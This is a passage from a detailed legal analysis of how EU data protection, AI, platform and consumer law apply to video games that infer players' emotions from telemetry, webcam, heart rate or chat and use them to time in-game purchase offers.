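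Few studios would lose much money from the error. The 180,000 wrong flags would produce more advertisements, and a calm player who sees a discount may still buy the weapon. The studio might also argue that a rough guess is accurate enough for choosing a discount. The GDPR does tie accuracy to purpose, but this argument would let a company lower the standard by choosing a trivial purpose. The same guess would matter far more if the studio sold it to an insurer or an employer. The AEPD guide warns that faulty inferences from gameplay could lead to a player being refused a loan or a job.

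#### Correcting a feeling

The guide applies the Article 16 right to correction to algorithmic classifications, such as a skill rating, behavioural score or toxicity flag, if they contain "demonstrable errors". It does not explain how a player could demonstrate that they were not frustrated at a particular moment.

Whether a player can have an inferred emotion corrected depends largely on how the studio records it. If the database entry is "frustrated", the player can reply that this is false. If the entry is "0.82", the studio can reply that the number is a probability and that a calm player may well be among the 18% who were not frustrated. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on profiling give a medical example. A doctor's computer may place a patient in a high-risk group for heart disease, and this classification is not necessarily inaccurate even if the patient never falls ill.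 The patient may still add a statement with further information. By analogy, the player could add "I was not frustrated" to the file but might not be able to have the score deleted as wrong.

In *Deldits* (C-247/23, 2025), a dispute over a fact that the person concerned knows best, the CJEU held that Hungary had to correct the gender recorded in a refugee's asylum file and could ask for reasonable evidence, but not for proof of surgery. Gender identity lasts, and other people can often confirm it, but the only evidence of a player's momentary frustration is the player's word and the telemetry that produced the score.

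A company also normally has a month to answer a request, but the feeling and the offer are over within minutes. The right to restrict processing may be more useful, because a player who disputes the accuracy of a score can require the studio to stop using it while the studio checks it. The guide suggests that games could freeze some profiling in such cases. For game characters that remember a player's choices, it also recommends a simple in-game way to correct what they remember. A similar tool for moods would be easy to build, but each correction would also give the studio a new label for improving its model.

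### What players can find out

Players can use most of their rights only if the studio tells them what it does with their data. In *Másdi* (C-169/23, 2024), the CJEU treated data that an organisation generates itself as data it has not obtained from the person, which suggests that Article 14 applies to a frustration score. Under that article, a notice can name categories of data without listing individual scores. The AEPD guide goes further and recommends that studios explain in plain terms which monetisation inferences they draw, such as the risk that a player will leave or a tendency to spend a lot, and how they use them. It also recommends that studios keep a record each time they place a player in a behavioural segment.

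A player can request the score itself under Article 15 if the studio still has it, because the right of access covers inferred data. If the game calculates the score, shows the offer and then deletes it, the player will receive little more than a log of matches and purchases. The rules on storage and access conflict here, since deleting the score protects the player's privacy but also removes the evidence. The guide's record of segments would help if studios kept one.

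The guide also warns against answering access requests with a mass of technical logs that players can't understand. Studios should add explanations and let players see their profile categories in the game, at least in outline.

#### An explanation of the score

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) clarifies what an explanation of an automated decision must include. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment found her credit too weak. She asked the assessment company how it had reached that result. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A formula alone would not meet this requirement, nor would a description of every computing step. It might be enough to explain how different data about her would have changed the result.

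This is easy to do for the shooter. A good answer would be, "You had lost three matches in a row and were dying more often than usual. If you had lost only two, you would not have seen the offer." A complex model would need more work, but the studio could still test which changes in the player's data would have prevented the offer.

The studio might refuse because its model is a trade secret. According to the judgment, it would then have to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the secret against the player's right. But the right to this kind of explanation applies at least to automated decisions under Article 22, and may not apply to others. If the timed offer is not such a decision, the player may be entitled to the score but not the reasons for it.

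#### Portability

The right to data portability lets people take their data to another company in a machine-readable form when the legal ground for processing it is consent or contract. The AEPD guide says the right covers achievements, playtime and raw telemetry, but may not cover inferences such as "churn risk", a prediction that a player will leave. A player could therefore give a rival studio the data it needs to calculate a new frustration score, but might not be able to transfer the existing score, which may be what worries them.

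#### What the Omnibus would change

The Commission wants to make it easier to refuse access requests. Its proposal would let companies reject or charge for requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. At present, people do not have to give a reason for their requests. In *FT* (C-307/22, 2023), the CJEU held that a patient could have a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against his dentist.

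The proposal could affect a player who suspects that the shop exploited a losing streak and makes an access request for evidence to get the money back under consumer law, because the studio might call the request an abuse. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports a similar concern about employees. According to a study by the European Trade Union Institute, the proposal weakens the rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

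The EU governments' first compromise draft kept the new ground for refusing requests but required the company to show that the requester had an abusive intention. EDRi wants the law to add that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad or exploratory. That matters for emotion data, because a player who does not know which scores exist can only ask a broad question.

The Commission also proposed waiving the duty to inform people when their relationship with the data controller is simple and they probably know the essentials already. The governments' draft excludes high-risk processing and new purposes from this exemption. A studio that profiles players constantly would have trouble relying on either version.

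### Saying no

Article 21 gives players a right to object when the studio relies on legitimate interests. If a player objects, the studio must stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the player's interests. The right to object to direct marketing is absolute, so the studio must stop using the data for marketing and any related profiling.

A personalised discount in an individual player's shop looks like direct marketing. If so, the right to object to direct marketing would be the player's strongest right against the offer. The player would not have to prove that the score is wrong, that the offer caused harm or that frustration is sensitive. The AEPD guide mentions only the general right to object, which has an exception for compelling grounds, so it understates the protection for a player who objects to offers.

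The guide advises designers to build the part of the game that applies profiles as a separate module, so that they can switch it off when a player objects without breaking anything else. It also suggests that publishers keep a central register of objections that covers all their titles and still applies after a player reinstalls a game.

As with access, players must know about the profiling before they can object to it. The GDPR requires companies to draw attention to the right to object clearly and separately from other information, but players who read "you can object to personalised offers" would not learn that the offers depend on their moods.

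### Is a timed offer an automated decision?

Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects or "similarly significantly" affect a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Even with consent, the person must be able to obtain human review and contest the decision.

The shooter's offer is automated, since nobody at the studio looks at the score before the discount appears. The CJEU has interpreted "decision" broadly. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a German credit agency calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and passed it to banks. The agency argued that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning,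 an analytics supplier that sends a frustration score to the shooter's shop could not escape Article 22 by arguing that the studio displays the discount.

Whether the effect is significant is much less clear. In its guidelines on profiling, the Article 29 Working Party wrote that targeted advertising usually has no significant effect but can have one. The factors include how intrusive the profiling is, what people expect, how the company delivers the advertisement, and whether it uses what it knows about people's vulnerabilities. The effect can be significant, for example, when a person in financial difficulty regularly sees advertisements for expensive loans and goes further into debt.

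The shooter does badly on all of these factors, but a player usually spends only a few euros on a virtual weapon. The studio's best argument is that a player can close the shop, whereas the woman in *Dun & Bradstreet* had no way around the operator's refusal to give her a contract. But small sums add up. Her contract would have cost 120 euros a year, while a player who gives in to a five-euro offer twice a week spends 520 euros a year. A single offer to an adult probably falls outside Article 22, but repeated offers to a player whose spending is already out of control might well fall inside it. Under a recital, significant automated decisions also should not concern children.

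The AEPD guide does not settle the point. It describes many core features of modern games as "essentially 'automated decisions'", but its examples are bans, fraud blocks and matchmaking that affects access to rewards. It does say that suppliers of profiling services should document their logic well enough for publishers to explain to players why they saw a particular offer.

The Commission's Omnibus proposal would loosen Article 22. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) points out that the article would change from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a rule setting out when fully automated decisions are allowed. A company could call such a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The governments removed this change in their first compromise draft, and EDRi wants it to stay out. For the shooter, the change would matter less than it seems, because a timed discount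 is not necessary for any contract, whether a person or a machine decides on it.

### Impact assessments and children

The studio almost certainly has to do a data protection impact assessment before it launches the model, as Ienca and Malgieri argue for mental data in general. The AEPD guide lists extensive behavioural profiling and processing children's data among the activities that may require one. For riskier mechanics, such as dynamic pricing or keeping minors playing for longer, it suggests that the developer ask the publisher to do the assessment jointly. If the risk remains high after all safeguards, the studio must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data.

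The guide is strictest on children. Companies should assume that children are playing unless a game is clearly and demonstrably for adults only. When a company relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent's authorisation for children under 16, though member states may set a lower age, no lower than 13. The guide goes further, recommending that only accounts marked as adult be able to switch on profiling for monetisation.

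If studios followed this advice, it would also protect adults. Most players have never proved their age, so they would get the version of the shooter without the frustration model. Only players who had proved they were adults and agreed to the profiling would see the timed offer. But the boy on his sister's adult account would still be treated as an adult, and studios have a financial reason to make proving one's age quick and attractive.

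### The enforcement record

The leading decision on emotion analysis came in February 2022, when Hungary's data protection authority, the NAIH, fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, then about 700,000 euros. The bank recorded customer service calls and used software to analyse the recordings for keywords and signs of the speaker's emotional state. The software then ranked the calls by how dissatisfied the customer seemed, and staff used the ranking to decide whom to call back.

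The bank relied on legitimate interests such as quality control and keeping its customers. The authority found that the bank had not properly weighed those interests against the customers' rights. The bank had told callers that it recorded them but not that it analysed their voices, and customers could not effectively object. The authority found breaches of the rules on lawfulness, transparency, purpose limitation, information, objection and data protection by design. It treated the inferred emotions as ordinary personal data because the software did not use the voices to identify anyone.

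The decision is the best evidence that the ordinary rules can work for emotion data without Article 9. It also weakens the case for relying on impact assessments, because the bank's own assessment had classed the processing as high-risk and the bank still went ahead without effective safeguards.

A studio would find it hard to distinguish its case from the bank's. The bank used inferred emotion partly to help unhappy customers, a more sympathetic purpose than selling players a weapon. The bank's customers also knew that they were on the phone to a company that recorded them, while the shooter's players may not know that anyone is measuring anything.

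In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, five million euros. Users talk to Replika about their feelings, and the company advertised it as a way to improve their mood. The authority found that Luka had not identified a valid legal ground for processing personal data, had informed users poorly and had no effective age checks. These were again breaches of the ordinary rules, though the case was not about scoring emotions.

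Games have produced a complaint but no comparable decision. In April 2025, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority about the French publisher Ubisoft. A player had bought *Far Cry Primal*, a single-player game, but could not start it without going online and logging in to a Ubisoft account. He monitored his connection and found that the game contacted external servers 150 times in ten minutes, with some of the data going to Google, Amazon and the American software company Datadog. Ubisoft told him that the login confirmed that he owned the game and referred him to its terms and privacy policy. Noyb argues that Ubisoft had no legal ground for collecting the data because the collection was unnecessary, since the online store where he bought the game could already confirm that he owned it.

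The complaint does not mention emotion, but it challenges the collection of the data that variant A uses. If a publisher cannot justify routine telemetry in a single-player game, it will struggle to justify a frustration score calculated from that telemetry. The publisher of a multiplayer shooter has better reasons to log what players do, so a win for noyb would not settle the shooter's case. No decision appears to be public. The French authority would probably lead the investigation because Ubisoft is based in France, and cross-border cases are slow.

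## What the AI Act, platform law and consumer law add

Under the GDPR, a player who wants to stop the shooter's timed offer has to argue about legal grounds and fairness, often without knowing that the score exists. Four other EU laws bear on the offer. The AI Act regulates the software that infers the player's emotion, the Digital Services Act (DSA) restricts some of the advertising that may follow, the ePrivacy Directive protects the data on the player's device, and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers the sale. Only the AI Act has rules specifically on emotion. Those rules depend on the type of input, so they cover the webcam in variant B but not the telemetry in variant A.

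### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Article 3(34) defines biometric data much as the GDPR does, as personal data from technical processing of bodily or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the GDPR, it does not require that the data can identify anyone.

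The AI Act's definition of biometric data has no identification requirement. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat this omission as deliberate and call the definition broad. The guidelines do not bind courts, and a studio's lawyer could point to recital 14 of the Act, which ties the term to the GDPR's definition. But the Commission's reading is more convincing, because software can detect a scowl without identifying the person, so an identification requirement would leave the emotion rules with almost nothing to regulate.

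On that reading, variant B is emotion recognition as soon as the software labels a raised eyebrow "frustrated". Variant C probably is too, because the Commission counts heartbeats, eye movements and electrical activity in the brain as behavioural biometrics. Its 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk AI seem to support this. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, they class smartwatch software that detects feelings while tracking heart rate as high-risk.

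The definition leaves out physical states such as pain and fatigue, as well as the mere detection of an expression. A game can therefore count a player's smiles without doing emotion recognition, unless it concludes from them that the player is happy. The European Commission rejects the idea that a company could escape the definition by calling anger an "attitude". Similarly, a score labelled "likelihood of quitting" would fall under the word "intentions" in the definition if the studio derived it from a face.

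The AI Act also covers a case that the GDPR probably does not, in which an offline console reads the player's face only to adjust the next level. The publisher may still be the provider of an emotion recognition system, because the Act regulates whoever puts the product on the market.

### Text, keystrokes and triggers

For variants A and D, the hard question is what counts as biometric data. According to the European Commission, a system that infers emotion from the way someone types uses biometric data, but one that infers it from the content of a written text does not. A model that measures the pauses between a player's keystrokes is therefore inside the definition, while a model that reads the player's sentence "I hate this map" is outside it.

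In variant D, the typed messages are therefore outside and the pitch and volume of the voice are inside. A studio might transcribe the voice chat, delete the recording and analyse only the words. The Commission's example concerns written text, so it does not settle this case, but the studio could reasonably argue that a transcript is just text.

A voice moderation tool that scores anger, as ToxMod does for *Grand Theft Auto Online*, seems to meet the definition because it analyses the sound of the voice. Its operators could reply that the system's purpose is to find abuse and that the anger score is only a step towards that. This reply has some basis, since the definition refers to the system's purpose, but it is weak for a tool that produces a separate emotion score.

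The Commission's description of behavioural biometrics fits game controllers quite well, although its typing examples do not mention them. The description refers to the distinctive characteristics of people's movements and motor skills as they perform a task, including rhythm and pressure. A modern controller reports how far the player has pulled the trigger and the exact position of each stick, many times a second. As early as 2003, Jonathan Sykes and Simon Brown found that players pressed gamepad buttons harder when the game was more difficult.

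Trigger pressure, stick tremor and the rhythm of button presses are therefore probably biometric data under the AI Act if a system processes them to infer a feeling. They come from the player's body, as keystrokes do. Defeats, deaths, purchases and the choice of weapon are different because they are events in the game. Pressing a button to cause them does not make them biometric data, just as typing a message does not make its words biometric data. The Commission also writes that the relevant behavioural characteristics are those "based on biometric features", and it excludes social media activity from biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by their biometric data).

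"Play style" falls on both sides of this distinction. A preference for hiding over attacking is a choice about the game and resembles the content of a text. The rhythm of a player's sniper shots, which the Spanish and Belgian authorities think could single someone out, is closer to a signature. A court could classify reaction time and aiming accuracy either way, since they measure motor skill but depend heavily on the weapon, the opponent and the internet connection.

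The result depends on small design choices. The invented model for variant A uses only defeats in a row (*L*) and extra deaths per minute (*D*), so it is not emotion recognition. Suppose the studio adds *T*, the amount by which the player is pulling the trigger harder than usual, measured in standard deviations:

z = −2.2 + 0.8·L + 0.7·D + 0.6·T

A player with three defeats, 1.3 extra deaths a minute and T = 0.65 gets z = 1.5 and a score of 0.82, as before. The player sees the same offer at the same moment, but the studio now probably operates an emotion recognition system. If the trigger adds little accuracy, a studio familiar with the AI Act will leave it out.

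### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The text of the ban does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission interprets it as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, so that it matches the Act's other emotion rules. On the Commission's view, the ban therefore does not cover an employer who infers frustration from the content of staff emails.

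The ban has little effect on ordinary players, because the Commission states that the ban does not cover emotion recognition aimed at customers, even when a company uses it to choose advertisements. The ban does affect some people who play games as part of their job or schooling. The Commission interprets the workplace broadly enough to include contractors, trainees and volunteers. An esports team that used heart rate to monitor its players' nerves would have trouble defending the practice, since the Commission does not accept general stress monitoring as a medical or safety reason.

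A studio may want to run the webcam model on paid playtesters to find out which level annoys people. If the testers are workers, the ban seems to apply, even though the studio is judging the level and not the tester. The Commission allows emotion recognition for training when the results don't affect the working relationship, and a studio could argue that playtesting is similar. If that argument fails, the studio could use the model on customers at home but not on its paid testers.

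In education, the Commission gives the example of a language app that recognises emotions. Learners may use it on their own, but a school may not require pupils to use it. The same would apply to an educational game that reads pupils' faces and gets easier when they look frustrated.

### High-risk status and the duty to tell players

Outside work and education, the AI Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk (Annex III, point 1(c)). A company that puts a high-risk system on the market has to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document the system, keep logs, state how accurate it is and design it so that a person can oversee it. These are product safety rules, so they would not stop the studio in variant B from using an accurate model to sell weapons. They would force it to measure how often its model mislabels concentration as frustration, which nobody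 can now compel it to publish.

The studio does not have to do any of this yet. The high-risk duties for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the AI half of the Digital Omnibus, which negotiators agreed on in May, postponed them. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists 2 December 2027 as the new date. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives delays in preparing technical standards as one of the reasons. It is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Steptoe. The amendment also added two prohibitions, but they concern sexual imagery, not emotion.

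The bans that have applied since 2 February 2025 and the Article 50(3) duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition, which has applied since 2 August 2026, both stayed in place. At present, the studio in variant B must therefore tell players about the system but does not have to show that it works. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date. For a live game with monthly updates, that exemption may not last long.

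The AI Act's duty to inform is modest. In guidelines adopted on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) gives an example that closely fits the shooter, in which a pop-up tells players before a computer game starts that the game is recording their face and capturing their emotions. The notice must come no later than the first exposure, and it must reach children too. The AI Act does not require the notice to give the reason for the recognition, which the Commission leaves to data protection law. The Commission adds that a notice does not make the use lawful.

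Video Games Europe (2026), the games industry's trade association, had wanted the guidelines to exclude AI-enabled games from Article 50 altogether, because the Commission had once named them as an example of minimal risk. Failing that, it wanted studios to be able to make any disclosures in places such as the terms of service, the credits or the settings menu. Its arguments were about computer-controlled characters and generated images, where it is reasonable to assume that players know they are looking at fiction. It did not comment on the section about emotion recognition, where the argument would not apply because players cannot see that a camera is scoring their mood.

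These rules produce odd results for existing products. *Nevermind*, which people buy because it reacts to their fear, appears to be a high-risk system with a duty to inform, while a shooter that secretly infers players' frustration from their defeats and uses it to sell them weapons is not high-risk and has no such duty.

### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5(1)(a) is the AI Act's most promising rule for the shooter, because it does not depend on biometric data. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if all three conditions are met. The technique must aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely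 to do so.

The first condition is a problem for the studio. The European Commission contrasts lawful persuasion with manipulation, and its example of manipulation is an emotion recognition system that secretly infers consumers' feelings to offer them higher-priced products when they are more likely to buy. The studio would point out that the shooter offers a discount instead, but the technique is otherwise the same, and the discount brings in money the studio would not have earned from a calm player. The studio does not need to intend any harm.

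The harm condition is much harder to meet. The Commission understands significant harm as a significant adverse effect on physical or mental health or on financial interests. It suggests considering the harm's severity, scale, duration and reversibility, its cumulative effects, and the vulnerability of the people affected. Losing five euros on a virtual weapon is not significant harm on any of these measures. This holds even if a million players each lose five euros, because the Commission also requires a material and significant effect on the individual in every case.

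Two such offers a week add up to an amount that may be serious for a player on a low income, and a compulsive player may spend many times that. The ban extends to harm that a company could reasonably have foreseen, and a publisher whose records show an account's spending doubling every month cannot easily claim that the harm was unforeseeable. The same model could therefore be lawful for most of the shooter's players and prohibited because of the harm it predictably does to a few. A studio that wanted to stay clear of the ban would stop showing timed offers to its heaviest spenders, which would be costly because free-to-play games often depend on those players' spending.

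The Commission gives an example of emotion recognition without significant harm: a music platform that infers listeners' moods and recommends matching songs, while avoiding too many depressing ones. Most timed offers will be closer to this example than to the cases the ban clearly covers, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The Commission also advises interpreting the ban narrowly, because breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover.

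Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Being upset after three defeats is none of these. The European Commission excludes loneliness and grievances because anyone may experience them, and the same reasoning applies to frustration. This is awkward because emotion models detect passing states that anyone may experience.

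The article has more force for children, and one of the Commission's examples is a game that uses AI to analyse children's individual behaviour and preferences, then creates personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The Commission lists consequences including lost sleep, poor results at school and social difficulties. The example includes no camera or sensor, so the ban can cover a system that uses only telemetry. There is also no need to show that the technique impaired the child's ability to make an informed decision. Significant harm is still required, though the Commission accepts that a risk tolerable for adults may be unacceptable for children. An occasional discount shown to the boy on his sister's account would probably still fall outside the ban.

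A practice that escapes all these bans may still be unlawful under other laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out.

### Advertising rules and the games they cover

The Digital Services Act contains two relevant bans on targeted advertising. Article 26(3) prohibits online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with the GDPR's special categories of data. Article 28(2) prohibits them from showing advertisements based on profiling with any personal data when they know with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. Neither has an exception for consent, which makes Article 26(3) stricter than the GDPR. If the pulse from variant C is health data, a platform could not use it to target advertisements even if the player consented.

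Both bans apply only to online platforms. The DSA defines these as services that store information provided by users and disseminate it to the public at those users' request, unless this is a minor and purely ancillary feature of another service. "The public" means a potentially unlimited number of people. A game in which players publish their own levels for anyone to play, such as Roblox, fits the definition well, as do app stores and game shops with public reviews. The invented shooter probably does not, because its players talk to a few teammates at a time and a feature such as a custom emblem is ancillary. If the studio added a public library of maps made by players, that part of the service might become a platform. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than ten million euros in turnover or assets are exempt from these rules.

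The DSA's definition of an advertisement is a further obstacle. Article 3(r) defines it as information that a platform presents in return for payment for promoting it. Nobody pays the shooter's publisher to promote its own weapon in its own shop, so the timed offer is probably not an advertisement, even if the game is a platform. The bans would apply if a platform game let an outside advertiser, such as a betting company or another publisher, pay to reach players when they are frustrated. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga hoped that the DSA's disclosure rules would help against emotional manipulation, but those rules depend on the same definition.

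Beyond advertising, Article 28(1) requires platforms accessible to minors to take appropriate and proportionate measures for their privacy, safety and security. In its July 2025 guidelines on this duty, the Commission advised platforms not to expose children to manipulative commercial practices that may lead to unwanted spending, and mentioned loot boxes. An offer timed to a child's frustration in a game on such a platform would be hard to reconcile with that advice, whatever data was used to time it.

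### Reading data from the player's device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law behind cookie banners, requires a company to get consent before it stores information on a user's device or accesses information stored there. The company does not need consent for what is strictly necessary to transmit a communication or to provide an online service that the user has explicitly requested. In *Planet49* (C-673/17, 2019), the CJEU held that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal data, so a studio cannot avoid it by arguing that a random identifier identifies nobody.

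A phone, a PC or an online console is such a device. The EDPB's guidelines on Article 5(3) also cover results that software calculates on the device and then sends over the network. If a game computes the frustration score on the console to keep the raw telemetry private, but the console sends the studio the score, or the fact that it passed 0.8, the studio has gained access to information on the device and needs consent unless an exception applies. The exception for strictly necessary access does not cover using the score to time an offer, because playing a shooter does not require it.

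In December 2022 the French data protection authority fined Voodoo, a mobile games publisher, three million euros for breaking this rule. When iPhone users refused advertising tracking, Voodoo still read a technical identifier from their phones and used it for advertising. The violation was fairly easy to prove, because an inspector can watch what a phone sends.

But the rule applies to collection, and a multiplayer shooter has to collect a lot of data to work, including where each player is standing and who has just died. If the publisher calculates the score on its own server from those records, it can argue that it has read nothing from the device beyond what the match required, and that any later use is a matter for the GDPR. Regulators would answer that access is exempt from consent only if all of its purposes are necessary. The publisher's argument is strongest for defeats and deaths,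 the two inputs that the invented model uses, and much weaker for trigger pressure that a separate analytics kit transmits.

### Unfair commercial practices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits businesses from treating consumers unfairly before, during or after a sale. It applies whether or not the offer involves AI, biometric data, personal data or a platform, so it covers all four variants of the shooter. The European Commission notes that it lacks the AI Act's threshold of significant harm. The central test is whether a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have taken. An authority does not have to prove that the practice actually changed a consumer's decision.

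Under the directive, aggressive practices include those that use undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to pressure consumers in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. One factor is whether the trader exploits a misfortune or circumstance that it knows about and that is grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Losing three matches seems unlikely to be grave enough. But the trader's knowledge of the consumer's state, which is usually hard to prove, should be easier to prove here because the studio recorded that state as a numerical score.

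The studio's tests could supply more evidence. Suppose 2% of players accept the discount at a random moment and 4% accept it when the score is above 0.8. An authority could argue that the timing doubles sales because it weakens people's judgement. The studio could reply that a player who keeps losing has a better reason to want a better weapon. Both explanations fit the figures, but refund requests the next morning or a survey of buyers a day later would help distinguish between them.

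The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, but in *Compass Banca* (C-646/22, 2024) the CJEU accepted that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair even this person's decisions. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive goes further for personalised practices, treating vulnerability as something that can depend on the situation. In one of its examples, a trader detects that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and times emotional advertisements accordingly. In another, a trader uses a player's history of buying random items in a video game to target them with similar offers. Neither example binds a court, but together they closely resemble the case of the shooter, and neither involves a sensor.

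Authorities do enforce this law against games. In 2024 the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic Games, the publisher of *Fortnite*, more than 1.1 million euros, partly for phrases that pressed children to buy and countdown timers that misled them about how long items would be available. Epic disputed the decision. As with TikTok's pop-ups, the evidence was visible on the screen, whereas the evidence about the shooter's offer would not be.

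A related duty in the Consumer Rights Directive might at least give an authority a hint. Online traders must tell consumers when they have personalised a price by automated decision-making, and a discount that appears only above a certain score seems to qualify. Traders need not say what the personalisation relied on, so in variant B a player could see one message at launch about the camera reading emotions and another at the checkout about a personalised price, and still not connect them.

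### Where the gap is

The table compares the four variants, assuming an adult who plays at home and a publisher that holds the score. The last column covers rules aimed specifically at using emotion data, or the signals behind it, to sell. It leaves out general rules that apply to every variant, such as fairness under the GDPR, the ban on unfair commercial practices and the AI Act's ban on significantly harmful manipulation.

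| Variant | Personal data? | Special category data? | Emotion recognition under the AI Act? | Specific limit on using it to sell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: telemetry | Yes | No, for a single evening | No, unless the model uses trigger pressure, rhythm or similar signals | None |
| B: telemetry and webcam | Yes | Probably not | Yes | None |
| C: telemetry and heart rate | Yes | The pulse probably is; the score probably is not | Yes | Explicit consent for the pulse; no paid advertisements based on it if the game is an online platform |
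| D: telemetry and chat | Yes | Some messages almost certainly are; the score probably is not | Yes for the sound of the voice, no for the words | The same limits as in C, for sensitive messages only |

The widest gap is in variant A, where a company infers emotion from behaviour without using biometric data. The score is personal data, but no rule in force treats it differently from a record of which map the player prefers. The same is true of the typed words in variant D, except where a message reveals something on the GDPR's sensitive list. This kind of inference is also the easiest, since it needs no camera, headset or permission prompt that might alert the player. A studio that finds the high-risk rules too expensive can switch off the webcam, infer emotion from behaviour instead, and keep making the offer.

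A hand-written instruction to show the discount after three defeats could even replace the model, and it is probably not an AI system. The Commission's separate guidelines on that term also place some uses of logistic regression, the method behind the invented score, outside the Act. The designer may have written the instruction with the player's frustration in mind, but there would be no emotion score for an authority to find.

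The gap is different in Variant B. The webcam system falls fully within the AI Act, but for an adult customer the Act requires only a notice now and documentation from December 2027. Short of significant harm, the Act lets the studio use the score for any purpose.

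## Pending law and reform proposals

Lawmakers could restrict offers timed to an adult player's inferred bad mood by regulating either the sale or the data. The Commission's new consumer bill, the Digital Fairness Act, regulates the sale. Scholars, regulators and international bodies have proposed regulating the data, but none of their proposals is yet an EU bill.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, re-enact its substance as a regulation and add a chapter on digital practices. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation was chosen mainly for enforcement, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, without national laws in between. In the largest cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company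 up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Any breach of the new chapter would automatically count as an unfair practice.

The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) names online profiling as a target, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes". This concern covered emotion from the start. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) lists advertisements that exploit "negative mental states" among the practices that worried the Commission, and A&L Goodbody's *Digital Fairness Act* mentions emotional states and financial stress. The impact assessment's preferred option included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the ban is not in Article 12, which covers personalised advertising. Neither that article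 nor the one on personalised prices has a rule on inferred emotion.

#### Advertisements and prices

Article 12 would prohibit a trader from targeting advertisements by profiling when it knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or when it uses the GDPR's special categories of data. The DSA already has both bans, but only for online platforms, and the invented shooter probably isn't one. In variant C, the studio could no longer use players' pulse to target advertisements if the pulse is health data, and in variant D it could not use messages about illness or religion. For adults, Article 12 would not change the outcome in variants A and B.

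This assumes that a discount in the game's own shop is an advertisement. The DSA's definition covers only promotion that somebody pays the platform for, whereas the definition in the EU's 2006 directive on misleading advertising covers any representation that a trader makes to promote its own goods. If the legislators choose the DSA's definition, the shooter's offer falls outside Article 12 in every variant.

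Article 13 looks like a closer fit, because a discount that only some players see is a personalised price. It would prohibit pricing based on profiling "in a manner that is reasonably likely to cause harm" when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The studio would argue that a lower price harms nobody. An authority could answer that the player would have bought nothing without the discount. That argument is reasonable for a player who buys twice a week but weak for one who bought once.

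The knowledge requirement also favours studios with inaccurate models. In the earlier calculation, a model that was right 80% of the time was right about only 31% of the players it flagged. Even if frustration counted as a vulnerability, a studio with that model could plausibly say that it never knew with reasonable certainty that any flagged player was frustrated, a defence unavailable to a studio with an excellent model.

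Articles 12 and 13 both add that traders need not process extra data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. This is sensible, because a duty to find vulnerable people would in practice require traders to profile everybody. But the rule also lets a studio remain unaware of compulsive play that it could detect from its logs. Meineck (2026) adds in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* that companies could still charge other people more because they look well-off.

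#### Who is vulnerable?

Under the current directive, a consumer may be particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. Article 5(3) of the proposal would replace infirmity with disability and add any specific "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as categories such as age.

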